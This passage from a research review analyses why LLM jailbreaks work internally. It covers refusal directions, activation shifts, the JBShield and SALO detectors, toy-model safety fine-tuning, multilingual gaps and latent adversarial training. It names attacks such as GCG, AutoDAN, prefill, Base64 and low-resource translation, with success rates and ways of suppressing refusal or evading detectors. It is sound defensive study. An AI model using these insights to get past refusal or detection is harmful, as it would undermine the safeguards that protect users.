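| Many mechanisms | In different places for different attacks | A predictor of success works on attacks it was not trained on |

Some of these are compatible. A jailbreak could leave an upstream trace and still look harmless at the last token, for example.

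### A separate state in vision-language models

The clearest evidence for a separate state comes from models that accept images as well as text. Adding an image often makes these models less likely to refuse, even when the text is openly harmful. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the image makes the request look harmless to the model.

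Earlier studies had concluded that it does, but they mostly moved the harmful content from the text into an image. For example, "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices" became "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", paired with a picture of hacking. Either the rewording or the image could then explain the jailbreak, and a picture may not convey an abstract harm such as fraud. Wei, Li and colleagues kept the harmful wording, so the image was the only change.

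One study ran 7,290 harmful image-text prompts and 3,000 ordinary ones through three models, then sorted the harmful prompts by whether the model refused. In layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first principal component separated ordinary prompts from harmful ones, whether refused or answered. The second separated refused prompts from answered ones. In the middle and deep layers, linear probes almost perfectly classified activations as ordinary, harmful but refused, or harmful and answered. The jailbreak state is therefore distinct from both the benign state and the refusal state. The other two models gave similar results.

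The separation from benign prompts is less certain than the separation from refused ones. The benign prompts come from a general instruction dataset and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks, so they also differ in wording and in kinds of image. Refused and answered prompts come from the same benchmarks, which makes that comparison fairer. Wei, Li and colleagues also point out that many harmful answers contain safety warnings, a sign that the model detected the harm. But the keyword list they use to find warnings includes common phrases such as "please note that", so it probably overcounts them.

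To isolate the part of the image's effect that matters for jailbreaking, they calculated

Δh = h(image and text) − h(text alone)

d = (μ_jail − μ_refused) / |μ_jail − μ_refused|

s = Δh·d

Here h is the last token's activation at one layer, and each μ is its average over a set of harmful prompts, one set that the model answered and one that it refused. The jailbreak-related shift is s. Dividing s by the length of Δh gives a cosine, which tends to be above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for benign prompts.

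Benign prompts score low because d is the difference between two averages, both taken over harmful prompts. Most of what those prompts have in common cancels out, leaving the difference between answering and refusing. Attaching a photo to an ordinary question changes the activation in many ways, but it doesn't move the model from refusing to answering, because the model would have answered without the photo.

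A small shift doesn't show where benign prompts lie, though, because they could already have been at the answering end of d before the image was added. The evidence for a separate state has to come from the PCA and the probes.

The jailbreak-related shift affects whether LLaVA answers harmful requests. Removing it from the model's activations cut attack success from 84.9% to 12.4% on the HADES benchmark and from 81.4% to 11.7% on MM-SafetyBench. Removing the same amount along a random direction changed attack success by less than one percentage point on both benchmarks. Adding a typical jailbreak's shift to harmful prompts that LLaVA had refused made it answer 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% for a random direction.

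Removing s returns the activation to the position along d that it had without the image, much as Yu and colleagues' reset restores the refusal signal. This should restore refusals under both the harmless-shift and separate-state accounts, so the intervention isn't evidence for one over the other.

On HADES prompts with the harm moved into the image, removal worked less well in LLaVA, where attack success fell only from 67.0% to 35.3%. This may be because LLaVA sometimes misses harm that only the picture conveys. But in ShareGPT4V-7B, removal cut success on the same test from 66.8% to 9.2%, so this can't be a general rule. Wei, Li and colleagues did not test text-only jailbreaks, and their largest model has 19 billion parameters. Without any defence, the image attacks succeeded on only 2.4% to 7.0% of prompts to Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, depending on the benchmark.

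### A second concept that overrides the first

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an override account for text. On this account, a model recognises a "toxic concept" in a jailbroken request just as it does in a plain one, but the jailbreak also activates a "jailbreak concept" that pushes the model to comply.

They find each concept by comparing two groups of prompts. They randomly pair prompts from the two groups, subtract one prompt's last-token activations from the other's, and stack the differences as rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition, which is like PCA but doesn't centre the data, gives the direction that best accounts for these differences. Harmful minus benign prompts gives the toxic concept, jailbreak minus benign gives a second version of it, and jailbreak minus harmful gives the jailbreak concept. To interpret a direction, they look up which vocabulary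 words it makes most probable.

These are some of the words for layer 24 of Mistral-7B. Plain harmful prompts gave "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical".

| Attack | Toxic concept | Jailbreak concept |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | caution, warning | yes, sure |
| DrAttack (splits the request and reassembles it) | caution, sorry | sure, response |
| GCG | caution, warning | CHANT, plaat |
| AutoDAN | character, persona, caution | character, persona |
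| Simple Adaptive Attacks (template plus searched suffix) | sure, sorry | sure, mystery |
| Prompts shared online | understood, received | understood, Hello |
| Puzzler (gives only indirect clues to the request) | bekan, implement | bekan, occas |

PAIR and DrAttack fit the account well. GCG fits only half of it, because its toxic concept yields warnings but its jailbreak concept yields fragments. Puzzler fits neither half, which is unsurprising because the attack never states the request. For Simple Adaptive Attacks, the first result for the supposed toxic concept is "sure".

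The method helps explain the poor fits. The "toxic" direction for an attack is whatever best distinguishes its prompts from ordinary instructions, which for a role-play template may be the role-play itself. The method also keeps only one direction, which discards all but the strongest difference. So the word lists show that some jailbreaks retain a warning signal, but they are weak evidence that every jailbreak does.

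Zhang and colleagues turned the account into a detector, which checks each concept at the layer where the two relevant groups differ most. For a single prompt x, the calculation amounts to two cosines:

cos(h(x) − average benign activation, toxic direction)

cos(h(x) − average harmful activation, jailbreak direction)

The detector flags a jailbreak if both exceed their thresholds. Across five models and nine attacks, it averaged an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 would mean no missed jailbreaks and no false alarms. It needed only 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration. With 10, its F1 score for PAIR on Mistral fell from 0.86 to 0.18.

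A companion defence adds the toxic direction and subtracts the jailbreak direction whenever the detector flags a prompt. It cut average attack success from 61% to 2%. The defence makes both edits at once, so this result can't show that the jailbreak concept was overriding the toxic one. Strengthening the toxic signal alone might have been enough, as it was for most harmful prompts in the Vicuna experiment.

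### Traces of refusal in the middle of the prompt

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, argue that the last token is the wrong place to look. They ran pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", through Qwen2.5-3B. They then copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused the harmless request.

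Copying from the harmful word itself often caused a refusal, as expected, since the copied activation represents a bomb. Copying from the token just after it had little effect in early layers but a very strong effect in intermediate layers. The effect then faded over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory. In a larger test with 160 pairs, copying a single token's activations into Llama-3.2-3B caused refusals over 60% of the time for the token just after the harmful word, compared with about 30% for the final token.

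These results come from plain requests, so they don't show what remains of the trace under a jailbreak. But a suffix cannot change any activation in the request before it, so GCG prompts always retain the trace of the plain request, even if the activations at the last token look entirely harmless. The same is true of a prefill, which comes after the whole prompt. AutoDAN is the more informative test because it places a template before the request, which could change the trace.

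Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO to look for the trace. SALO scans the activations of every token across about ten middle layers for local patterns and keeps the strongest responses. They trained it on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts after filtering out known jailbreaks. They set its threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts are worded to look harmful.

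| Model and attack | Attack success without a defence | Detected by SALO | Detected by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prefill | 75.2% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | 28.8% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | 44.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B, prefill | 85.0% | 99.4% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 55.4% | 96.5% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 96.8% | 98.8% | 32.0% |
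| Llama-3.1-8B, prefill | 60.2% | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | 11.7% | 85.4% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 45.6% | 100.0% | 98.8% |

The detection rates cover all attack prompts, including those the model refused. This matters little for AutoDAN on Mistral, where nearly every attack succeeded and SALO missed only 1.2%. For GCG on Llama, SALO missed 14.6% of prompts and only 11.7% succeeded, so on these figures it could have missed every successful one. A smaller test on Qwen is more reassuring. GCG succeeded on 18 of 70 requests, and SALO missed only one of those 18.

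Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full access to SALO and used GCG to try to evade it. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7%, often because the new suffixes changed how the model interpreted the request. Again, only one harmful answer went undetected. The search ran for only 50 steps, so an attacker who ran it longer might do better.

The 10% false-alarm rate is a chosen setting rather than a result. XSTest is a demanding test for false alarms, and everyday prompts would probably trigger fewer. But it contains no harmless requests wrapped in the same attacks, so SALO could be reacting partly to AutoDAN's dramatic framing.

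At the same false-alarm rate, projecting the last token's activation onto a refusal direction caught only 50% of plain harmful requests in Qwen and 13% in Llama, so it was a poor detector even without an attack. It caught 0% of GCG prompts in Qwen and 0.4% in Llama. The drop in Qwen is consistent with GCG suppressing the signal at the end of the prompt.

The name "refusal trajectory" may also be too specific. Copying an activation that represents a bomb will cause a refusal even if the activation represents only harmful content and the model decides to refuse later. That reading would fit Zhao and colleagues' claim that harmfulness and refusal appear at different tokens. It would also explain why, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, Base64 prompts may leave no trace if the model never decodes them well enough to recognise the harm.

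### One set of features or many

All these accounts are attempts to find something that successful jailbreaks share. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether such a shared feature exists. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five models. They report 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 methods and 300 requests would produce, so the total may include the requests with no attack applied.

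They trained probes on the last prompt token's activation to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can learn curved boundaries. When the training data included every attack, the probes were over 80% accurate on the two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

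Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Mean accuracy on the attack left out was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

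Differences in success rates between attacks could also explain why the probes fail on unfamiliar ones. The rates vary from a median of 26% to over 90% for the best attack on Ministral, so a probe can do well on familiar attacks by detecting which attack was used, which doesn't help with a new one. The samples may also be small, since the best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked on 14% of requests, or at most 42. Kirch and colleagues note that universal features could exist without their probes finding them.

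They also used the probes for steering, adjusting activations until a probe predicted that the jailbreak would succeed or fail. The small neural networks changed the rate of harmful answers more reliably than the linear probes did, with general ability held roughly constant. This suggests that linear probes miss some of what controls compliance.

Ball and colleagues found that subtracting one jailbreak's vector usually stops others. This is compatible with separate mechanisms, because subtraction works if the jailbreaks share one component whose removal can restore refusal, however much else differs between them. The other study tested prediction on new attacks, which is a stricter test because the boundary between success and failure must be in the same place.

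### How the results could fit together

Much of the disagreement could come from the method of measurement. We can add a third coordinate to the earlier two-dimensional example and set it to 0 for every anchor prompt. The harmful centre is now (5, 2, 0) and the harmless centre is (1, 5, 0). Suppose a jailbreak moves a request to (2, 5, 6).

The request's position along the line between the centres hasn't changed, and is still most of the way to the harmless side. But the request is now 6.1 units from the harmless centre, farther than the 5 units between the two centres. A study would correctly report a shift toward the harmless side if it measured position along the line, or a separate state if it trained a classifier on jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

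Lin and colleagues fitted their PCA only to harmful and harmless anchors, so it could not find a direction along which only jailbreaks vary. Wei, Li and colleagues included jailbreaks among the prompts they analysed, and their second component was such a direction. Zhang and colleagues subtract harmful prompts from jailbreaks. This subtraction will always yield a "jailbreak concept", whether or not that concept causes compliance.

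The results also differ partly because they come from different tokens. A jailbreak suffix doesn't change the middle of the request, so SALO can detect harm there even when a reading at the last token does not. This doesn't make the last-token reading wrong, because the model begins its answer from that token. A signal of harm in the middle of the request can prevent a harmful answer only if later computation uses it.

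The choice of layer also matters. Lin and colleagues read the final layer, where a jailbreak may resemble harmless requests only because the model is about to answer it. SALO reads the middle layers, and Zhang and colleagues choose a separate layer for each concept. Their toxic and jailbreak signals may be strongest in different layers, so a prompt could look harmful in one layer and harmless in another.

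These choices can't account for every difference between the results. In LLaVA, harmful prompts that the model answered stayed on the harmful side of the first principal component, whereas successful GCG prompts in Llama-2-7b moved halfway to the harmless centre. The type of attack is a likely reason, since an image leaves the harmful text unchanged and adds more input for the model to respond to. Measuring text and image attacks on the same model, with the same anchors, tokens and layers, would test this explanation.

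## A separate failure mechanism or a gap in safety-training inputs

In 2023, Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Neither explanation refers to the model's activations. The latent shift might be a third cause, or it might be how the first two appear in the activations.

### The two positions

The case for a separate mechanism starts with steering experiments. Ball and colleagues got models to answer plain harmful requests by adding jailbreak vectors to their activations, and Arditi and colleagues did so by removing the refusal direction. The models normally refuse such requests, so safety training had covered them well enough. Refusal failed because the activations changed, so a gap in safety-training inputs can't explain these failures.

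Others argue that the shift is the internal effect of a gap in safety-training coverage. Safety training teaches the model to refuse requests that have the features its harmful examples share. A harmful request without those features produces activations like those of harmless requests, because training never taught the model to separate the two. Supporters of this position answer the steering argument by saying that the steered activations never occurred in safety training either, so training also left a gap in activation space.

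That reply makes the position hard to refute. Almost any successful jailbreak counts as a coverage gap after the fact, and if unusual activations also count as inputs, every possible failure does. The position is testable only if it can be used to predict, from the safety data, which inputs will get past refusal.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two questions: why the model mishandled an input, which depends on its training history, and how it did so, which depends on its computation. For the stop-sign question in Base64, a lack of Base64 requests in the safety data would answer the first question, and an activation missing the component that triggers refusal would answer the second. Both answers can be true. The shift is an alternative explanation to the coverage gap only if it happens for reasons unrelated to what training covered.

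### A toy language with known safety data

The first question is hard to answer for commercial models because outsiders rarely know what their safety data contained. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on an artificial language, so they controlled every example.

The artificial language represents a request as a task applied to an object, such as "design" applied to "bomb". Each input has two task tokens followed by 15 to 25 text tokens, which stand for the object. Each task token specifies a rule that replaces every token in the vocabulary with another one. The correct answer is the text after both rules are applied in turn. If the first rule turns *a* into *c* and the second turns *c* into *f*, then *a* becomes *f* in the answer.

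The text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which starts from one symbol and repeatedly expands symbols into others according to rules with set probabilities. The expansions form a tree, and Jain and colleagues labelled some symbols at its third level "safe-dominant" and the rest "unsafe-dominant". For text generated from a safe-dominant symbol, eight of the ten tasks are safe and two are unsafe. For text generated from an unsafe-dominant symbol, two are safe and eight are unsafe. Two tasks are always safe, two are always unsafe, and six depend on the text, much as the safety of a request to "design" something depends on whether the object is a bicycle or a bomb.

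The models have about three million parameters and six layers. They first learned to carry out every task. Safety fine-tuning then taught them to keep carrying out tasks on safe inputs but to answer unsafe ones with a "null" token, which stands for a refusal. Jain and colleagues compared supervised refusal training, direct preference optimization (DPO) and unlearning, which trains the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer.

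### What safety fine-tuning changes

To see what the models had learned, Jain and colleagues compared their MLP weights before and after safety fine-tuning. If W is a weight matrix before and W′ is the same matrix after, the change is ΔW = W′ − W. Singular value decomposition splits its effect on an incoming activation a into simple parts:

ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ·a) uᵢ

Each vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is the output direction it maps to, and σᵢ is the strength of that mapping. The change affects an activation only to the extent that the activation has components along the vᵢ.

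Unsafe inputs had large projections onto the top few input directions vᵢ, while safe inputs had projections close to zero, so the change acts mainly on unsafe inputs. The output directions uᵢ lay mostly at right angles to everything the original matrix W could produce, that is, in the null space of W's transpose. Fine-tuning therefore left the old computation largely in place and added, for unsafe inputs, an output that the layer could not produce before.

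Some of this alignment with the null space would occur by chance. W maps 192 inputs to 768 outputs, so it can reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions. Even a random output direction would have a projection of about 0.87 onto the null space, out of a maximum of 1. The comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions is better evidence, because that model's changes were much less aligned with the null space.

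The earlier two-dimensional example shows how a jailbreak could avoid such a change. Suppose ΔW has a single input direction, v = (5, −1), and adds v·a units in a new third direction.

| Activation | Coordinates | Amount added by the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the harmless anchors | (1, 5) | 0 |
| Centre of the harmful anchors | (5, 2) | 23 |
| A harmful request, plain | (5, 1) | 24 |
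| The same request with a jailbreak | (2, 5) | 5 |

Later layers can refuse any request with a large third coordinate. The jailbroken request's third coordinate is only 5 units, so those layers treat it much like a harmless request. This describes how refusal fails in the toy case but doesn't explain why the jailbreak moved the request to (2, 5).

Fine-tuning produced separate clusters of safe and unsafe activations in the trained models, and the clusters were farther apart in deeper layers. The unsafe cluster also became stretched along one direction. Its largest singular value made up about 62% of the total, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. This may be related to the finding that one direction can control refusal in real chat models.

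Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of scaling the weight change ΔW, replacing W with W + αΔW and raising α from 0 to 1.5. The clusters moved apart as α grew. Beyond α = 1, the model with supervised training also became harder to jailbreak, with little loss on safe inputs. The models trained with DPO and unlearning did not improve in this way.

This result is a problem for a strict version of the coverage position, because the supervised model improved without seeing any new inputs. The improvement may work as in the toy example, where α = 1.5 gives the jailbroken request 7.5 units instead of 5, which could be enough to cross a threshold. Some jailbreaks may therefore succeed even though training partly extends to them, because the learned response is too weak.

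### Attacks on the toy models

Because Jain and colleagues knew the safety data, they could design each kind of attack deliberately. Two of the attacks imitate competing objectives by mixing safe and unsafe parts. The mixed-task attack combines a safe task with an unsafe one, like asking for the history of bombs and a design for one. The mixed-text attack generates the text from a symbol above both the safe-dominant and the unsafe-dominant ones, like asking for the design of a bicycle and a bomb.

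To study mismatched generalization, the researchers left two task tokens out of safety fine-tuning. Each does the same thing as another token that the safety data included, so it resembles a translation of a familiar word. A real-world counterpart is a request in Kannada to design a bomb, which Llama 2 70B answered after refusing the English version.

The last attack appends between one and ten "soft tokens", vectors that need not match any real token, and optimizes them by gradient descent until the model carries out the unsafe task.

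This table gives results for the model trained with DPO at the higher of two learning rates. "Carried out" is how accurately the model followed instructions it should have refused.

| Input | Carried out | How close successful attacks come to safe inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain unsafe | 11.8% | (baseline) |
| Mixed tasks | 31.5% | Closer than plain unsafe inputs, but least close of the three jailbreaks |
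| Mixed text | 97.2% | Much closer; the weight change affects them about as little as it affects safe inputs |
| Held-out task | 96.1% | Much closer |
| Soft tokens | Depends on their number | Closer as the number rises from one to ten |

The same model gave the null token on 99.6% of plain unsafe inputs, so the 11.8% in the plain unsafe row can't be a share of the same outputs. Jain and colleagues may have supplied the earlier tokens of the correct answer when scoring the later ones, which would work like a prefill attack. It is more useful to compare each attack's figure with the 11.8%.

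To measure closeness, Jain and colleagues used an activation's distance from the unsafe centre minus its distance from the safe centre:

τ(x) = |a(x) − μ_unsafe| − |a(x) − μ_safe|

A positive τ means the input is closer to the safe centre. The gap in τ between safe and attacked inputs shrank as attacks grew stronger. A clustering method without labels also did poorly at separating attacked inputs from safe ones.

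A third measure was how sensitive the model's most confident output was to small changes in the input. Fine-tuning had lowered this sensitivity for unsafe inputs, which all lead to the same null token, and raised it for safe ones. Jailbreaks moved the sensitivity back towards the range for safe inputs, but the two distributions did not fully merge.

All the attacks therefore produced a similar latent shift, although Jain and colleagues built them to imitate different causes. If that holds in real models, the shift is a later step that several causes share. Listing it as a third cause beside competing objectives and mismatched generalization would then count the same failure twice.

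The held-out tasks also support the coverage position most clearly, because they test a prediction made in advance. Jain and colleagues knew which two tokens the safety data lacked, and inputs with those tokens got past refusal. A stronger training method did little to prevent this. Across the three methods and both learning rates, the score for held-out tasks never fell below 92%, while the score for plain unsafe inputs ranged from 5% to 73%.

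### What the toy models leave out

The competing-objectives attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. Jain and colleagues define an unsafe training input as having two unsafe tasks and a safe one as having two safe tasks. They also generated each text in their safety data from a safe-dominant or an unsafe-dominant symbol, never from a symbol above both. So inputs that mix safe and unsafe tasks were missing from safety training, just as the held-out tasks were. The experiment compares several coverage gaps and can't show whether a conflict between trained goals would produce the same shift on inputs that training did cover.

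The toy models also have no representation of harm separate from refusal, because an input is unsafe only in that the correct response is the null token. A toy model therefore can't comply while still representing a request as harmful, which is the possibility Zhao and colleagues raised. Pre-training on ordinary text could give a chat model that separate representation by teaching it what a bomb does long before safety training begins.

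Jain and colleagues measured closeness only for successful attacks, and they took several of the measurements at the last text token, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. Successful attacks may look safe there partly because the model is about to carry out the task. This objection applies less to the projections onto the weight change, because they measure the input to the MLP layer before the change acts on it. But this analysis focuses on the last two of six layers, where the model may already have determined much of its answer.

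### The checks on Llama

Jain and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, comparing each pre-trained model with its chat version. They wrote about 50 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. They kept 100 of these for evaluation. Each prompt pairs a task with an object, such as "write" with "story" or "hijack" with "airplanes".

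The chat models formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe prompts, but the pre-trained models did not. The unsafe prompts contain words such as "steal" and "poison", but if vocabulary alone had produced the clusters, they should have appeared before fine-tuning too. In Llama 2, moving the weights gradually from the pre-trained to the chat version pushed the clusters apart. Fine-tuning also changed the space occupied by unsafe activations more than the space occupied by safe ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

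Meta never released a version of Llama 2 with instruction training but no safety training. The measured weight change therefore reflects all the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant, and part of the new structure may be unrelated to refusal.

The checks also used plain prompts, not jailbreaks, so they support the account of what safety fine-tuning does but not the claim that every kind of attack avoids it in the same way. The evidence for that claim in real models is mixed, since Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors transfer between attacks but Kirch and colleagues' probes often don't.

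### Languages as natural coverage gaps

Translation is a cleaner test than most jailbreaks because it keeps the request's meaning and adds no persuasion, role-play or instruction that could compete with refusal. If a translated request gets past refusal, the first explanation to consider is a gap in safety-training coverage.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They gave three chat models 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the replies back into English and used a classifier to judge whether the model had complied. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4%, 7.9% and 56.6%, respectively.

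The steering results suggest that languages share a refusal mechanism, which is present in Yoruba too, rather than each having its own. Removing the English refusal direction made the models comply in every language tested. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. In Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance from 58% to 28%.

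The models seem to have one refusal mechanism that works across languages, and some inputs fail to trigger it. The activations are consistent with this. In two-dimensional PCA plots, harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between the harmful and harmless clusters. Wang and colleagues also computed the average difference in activations between harmful prompts the model answered and those it refused. Adding this vector to the activations of refused prompts got 20% to 70% of them past refusal, and subtracting it from the activations of successful prompts restored nearly all refusals.

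This resembles what Ball and colleagues found with jailbreak vectors, except that nobody designed these prompts to get around refusal. An ordinary difference in language can apparently produce a similar shift. That supports treating the shift as what a gap in safety-training coverage looks like inside the model, at least for translated requests.

The silhouette score, which Wang and colleagues used to measure cluster separation, fits this account less well. It compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one. A score of 1 means clear separation, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap.

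| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: complied | Llama 3.1 8B: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: complied | Gemma 2 9B: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

In Gemma, the silhouette scores fall roughly as compliance rises. In Llama, German has the lowest score of the five languages but almost the lowest compliance, while Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the highest compliance. Qwen 2.5 7B shows the same anomaly for Yoruba. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is close to the harmless one. If they are right, the score is a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse.

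Wang and colleagues read activations at the closing tokens of the template, in the layer where the refusal direction works best. They note that they are measuring a step that comes after harm recognition, so the results don't show whether the models had already recognized the harm in the Yoruba requests.

They also infer weak safety training from the models' behaviour, without examining the training data. A model may fail to refuse a request in Yoruba partly because it knows the language poorly in general. The classifier's labels don't rule this out, because a confused reply could count as compliance even if it contains no useful help. Languages that the models handle well are better test cases. Korean may be one of them, and its compliance rate was 29.2% in Llama and 23.4% in Qwen.

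### The missing test on encodings

Encodings were Wei and colleagues' leading example of mismatched generalization, but Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Their finding that jailbreak vectors transfer therefore does not cover the standard attacks that exploit gaps in safety-training inputs. They did include payload splitting, which breaks a request into pieces for the model to reassemble. Subtracting its vector left 1% of attacks successful in Vicuna 13B and none in Vicuna 7B. But the pieces are still readable English, unlike Base64 text.

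The language study suggests why translating requests into Italian, the method used to derive the control vector, rarely worked as a jailbreak. In Llama 3.1 8B the compliance rate was 2.6% in Italian and 1.9% in English, and in Qwen 2.5 7B it was 9.6% in both. Refusal generalizes well to Italian, so there was hardly a gap to measure. A vector derived from Korean or Yoruba translations would have been a better test of whether jailbreaks that exploit gaps in safety-training coverage share the common shift.

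Small models often can't read encodings, which is one practical reason to leave them out. In Base64, the word "bomb" becomes "Ym9tYg==", which looks nothing like the original. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of its models could decode ROT13 and that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. Base64 prompts can't test mismatched generalization in a model that can't decode them.

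The same study also tested larger open models on 150 harmful prompts encoded in Base64. Qwen 2.5 14B gave replies above a set level of harmfulness 20.9% of the time, and the 32B version did so 17.8% of the time. After pruning, which removes selected weights, the rates fell to 2.0% and 3.1%. This hints that harmful answers to encoded prompts rely on some of the same weights as other harmful answers. The result concerns how the models produce answers, though, and doesn't show where the encoded requests lay in activation space.

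The closest measurement in a smaller model comes from *JailbreakLens*, where probes classified prompts from a code-completion attack as safe in Llama-2-7b. But when He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three types of probe gave "Sure" and "certain" at the safe end and "cannot" at the harmful end. The probes may have classified the prompts as safe because the model was about to answer them.

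Kirch and colleagues also covered leetspeak, a form of altered spelling that replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. However, their test on unfamiliar attacks used only the ten most successful methods, so it may provide little evidence about encodings.

A proper test would have to separate the effect of the encoding from the loss of harmfulness. The activations for plain and Base64 requests will differ enormously, mostly because one is English and the other is a string of characters. Encoding harmless requests too would allow the researcher to subtract that general difference:

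s = [a(harmful, encoded) − a(harmful, plain)] − [a(harmless, encoded) − a(harmless, plain)]

The first bracket is the latent shift, and the second is what encoding does to a harmless request. If encoding removes the difference between harmful and harmless requests, s is that difference reversed. In the two-dimensional example, it would be (1, 5) − (5, 2) = (−4, 3), which points exactly along the acceptance direction. If encoding doesn't change the difference, s is zero.

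The researcher could then subtract s from role-play jailbreaks, and subtract role-play vectors from encoded requests. If the vectors transferred in both directions, that would suggest encodings share the same later step. The test should use only requests that the model demonstrably decodes, since a string it can't decode would also erase the difference.

### Observations that would separate the positions

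Three further observations bear on whether the shift is anything more than a coverage gap.

| Observation | Result that favours a coverage gap | Result that favours a separate mechanism | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing inputs to safety training | The model refuses them and their shift disappears | The shift remains, or other attacks still produce it easily | Indirect |
| Run optimized attacks against the retrained model | Attacks fail, or succeed only with inputs unlike those added | Attacks soon succeed with inputs close to those added | Indirect |
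| Check whether the model complies while still representing harm | The harm signal is missing for the inputs that training left out | The harm signal survives but doesn't lead to refusal | Direct, with mixed results |

Jain and colleagues' toy language would suit the first test well, because moving the two held-out task tokens into the safety data would close a known gap and change nothing else. If inputs with those tokens then joined the unsafe cluster, the gap would clearly have caused their earlier shift. Jain and colleagues' existing comparison varies the training method while keeping the inputs fixed, so it shows that the method matters for some attacks but not what new inputs would do.

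Kirch and colleagues came close to running the same test on real models. As a baseline for their steering method, they fine-tuned the models for one epoch on the jailbreak data used to train their probes. They then evaluated the models on 100 plain harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether the jailbreaks in the fine-tuning data stopped working or what happened to the models' activations on them.

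The second test matters because developers can add only finitely many inputs, and an optimized attack searches for those they left out. In Jain and colleagues' soft-token attacks, such a search moved inputs steadily closer to the safe cluster, but the models' safety data stayed the same. After retraining, it would help to measure where a new attack moves the activations as well as whether it succeeds. Unrelated shifts from one attack to the next would suggest many separate gaps, while the same shift reached through different prompts each time would point to one weak step in the computation that adding prompts doesn't repair. Latent adversarial training is also relevant because it trains against changes in activations directly.

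Researchers have made the third observation most directly. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the harm signal usually survived suffix attacks but survived persuasion less often. A gap in recognizing harm can't explain the cases where the signal survived.

The coverage of safety training may still matter when a jailbreak succeeds even though the model recognizes the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues suggest two explanations for such cases, which match Wei and colleagues' two causes. If the model complies because safety training never linked recognized harm to refusal in that kind of prompt, the cause is mismatched generalization that occurs after the model recognizes the harm. If following instructions outweighs refusal, the cause is competing objectives. More varied refusal examples should fix a missing link, but a conflict between objectives could persist even when the safety data includes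 the same kind of prompt.

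## How latent adversarial training works and what it achieves

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while an optimization procedure, called the adversary, perturbs the model's activations. It is a variant of ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the model's inputs. Because LAT perturbs the activations directly, the developer doesn't first have to find prompts that shift them.

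### Why searching for prompts is slow and incomplete

In ordinary adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, trains the model to behave correctly on them, and repeats. The search is fairly easy for an image classifier because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient of the loss shows which changes do the most damage. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts, so an attack such as GCG has to try many token swaps.

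Robust refusal dynamic defence (R2D2) runs GCG during training and teaches the model to refuse requests with the resulting suffixes. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that R2D2 needs 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training.

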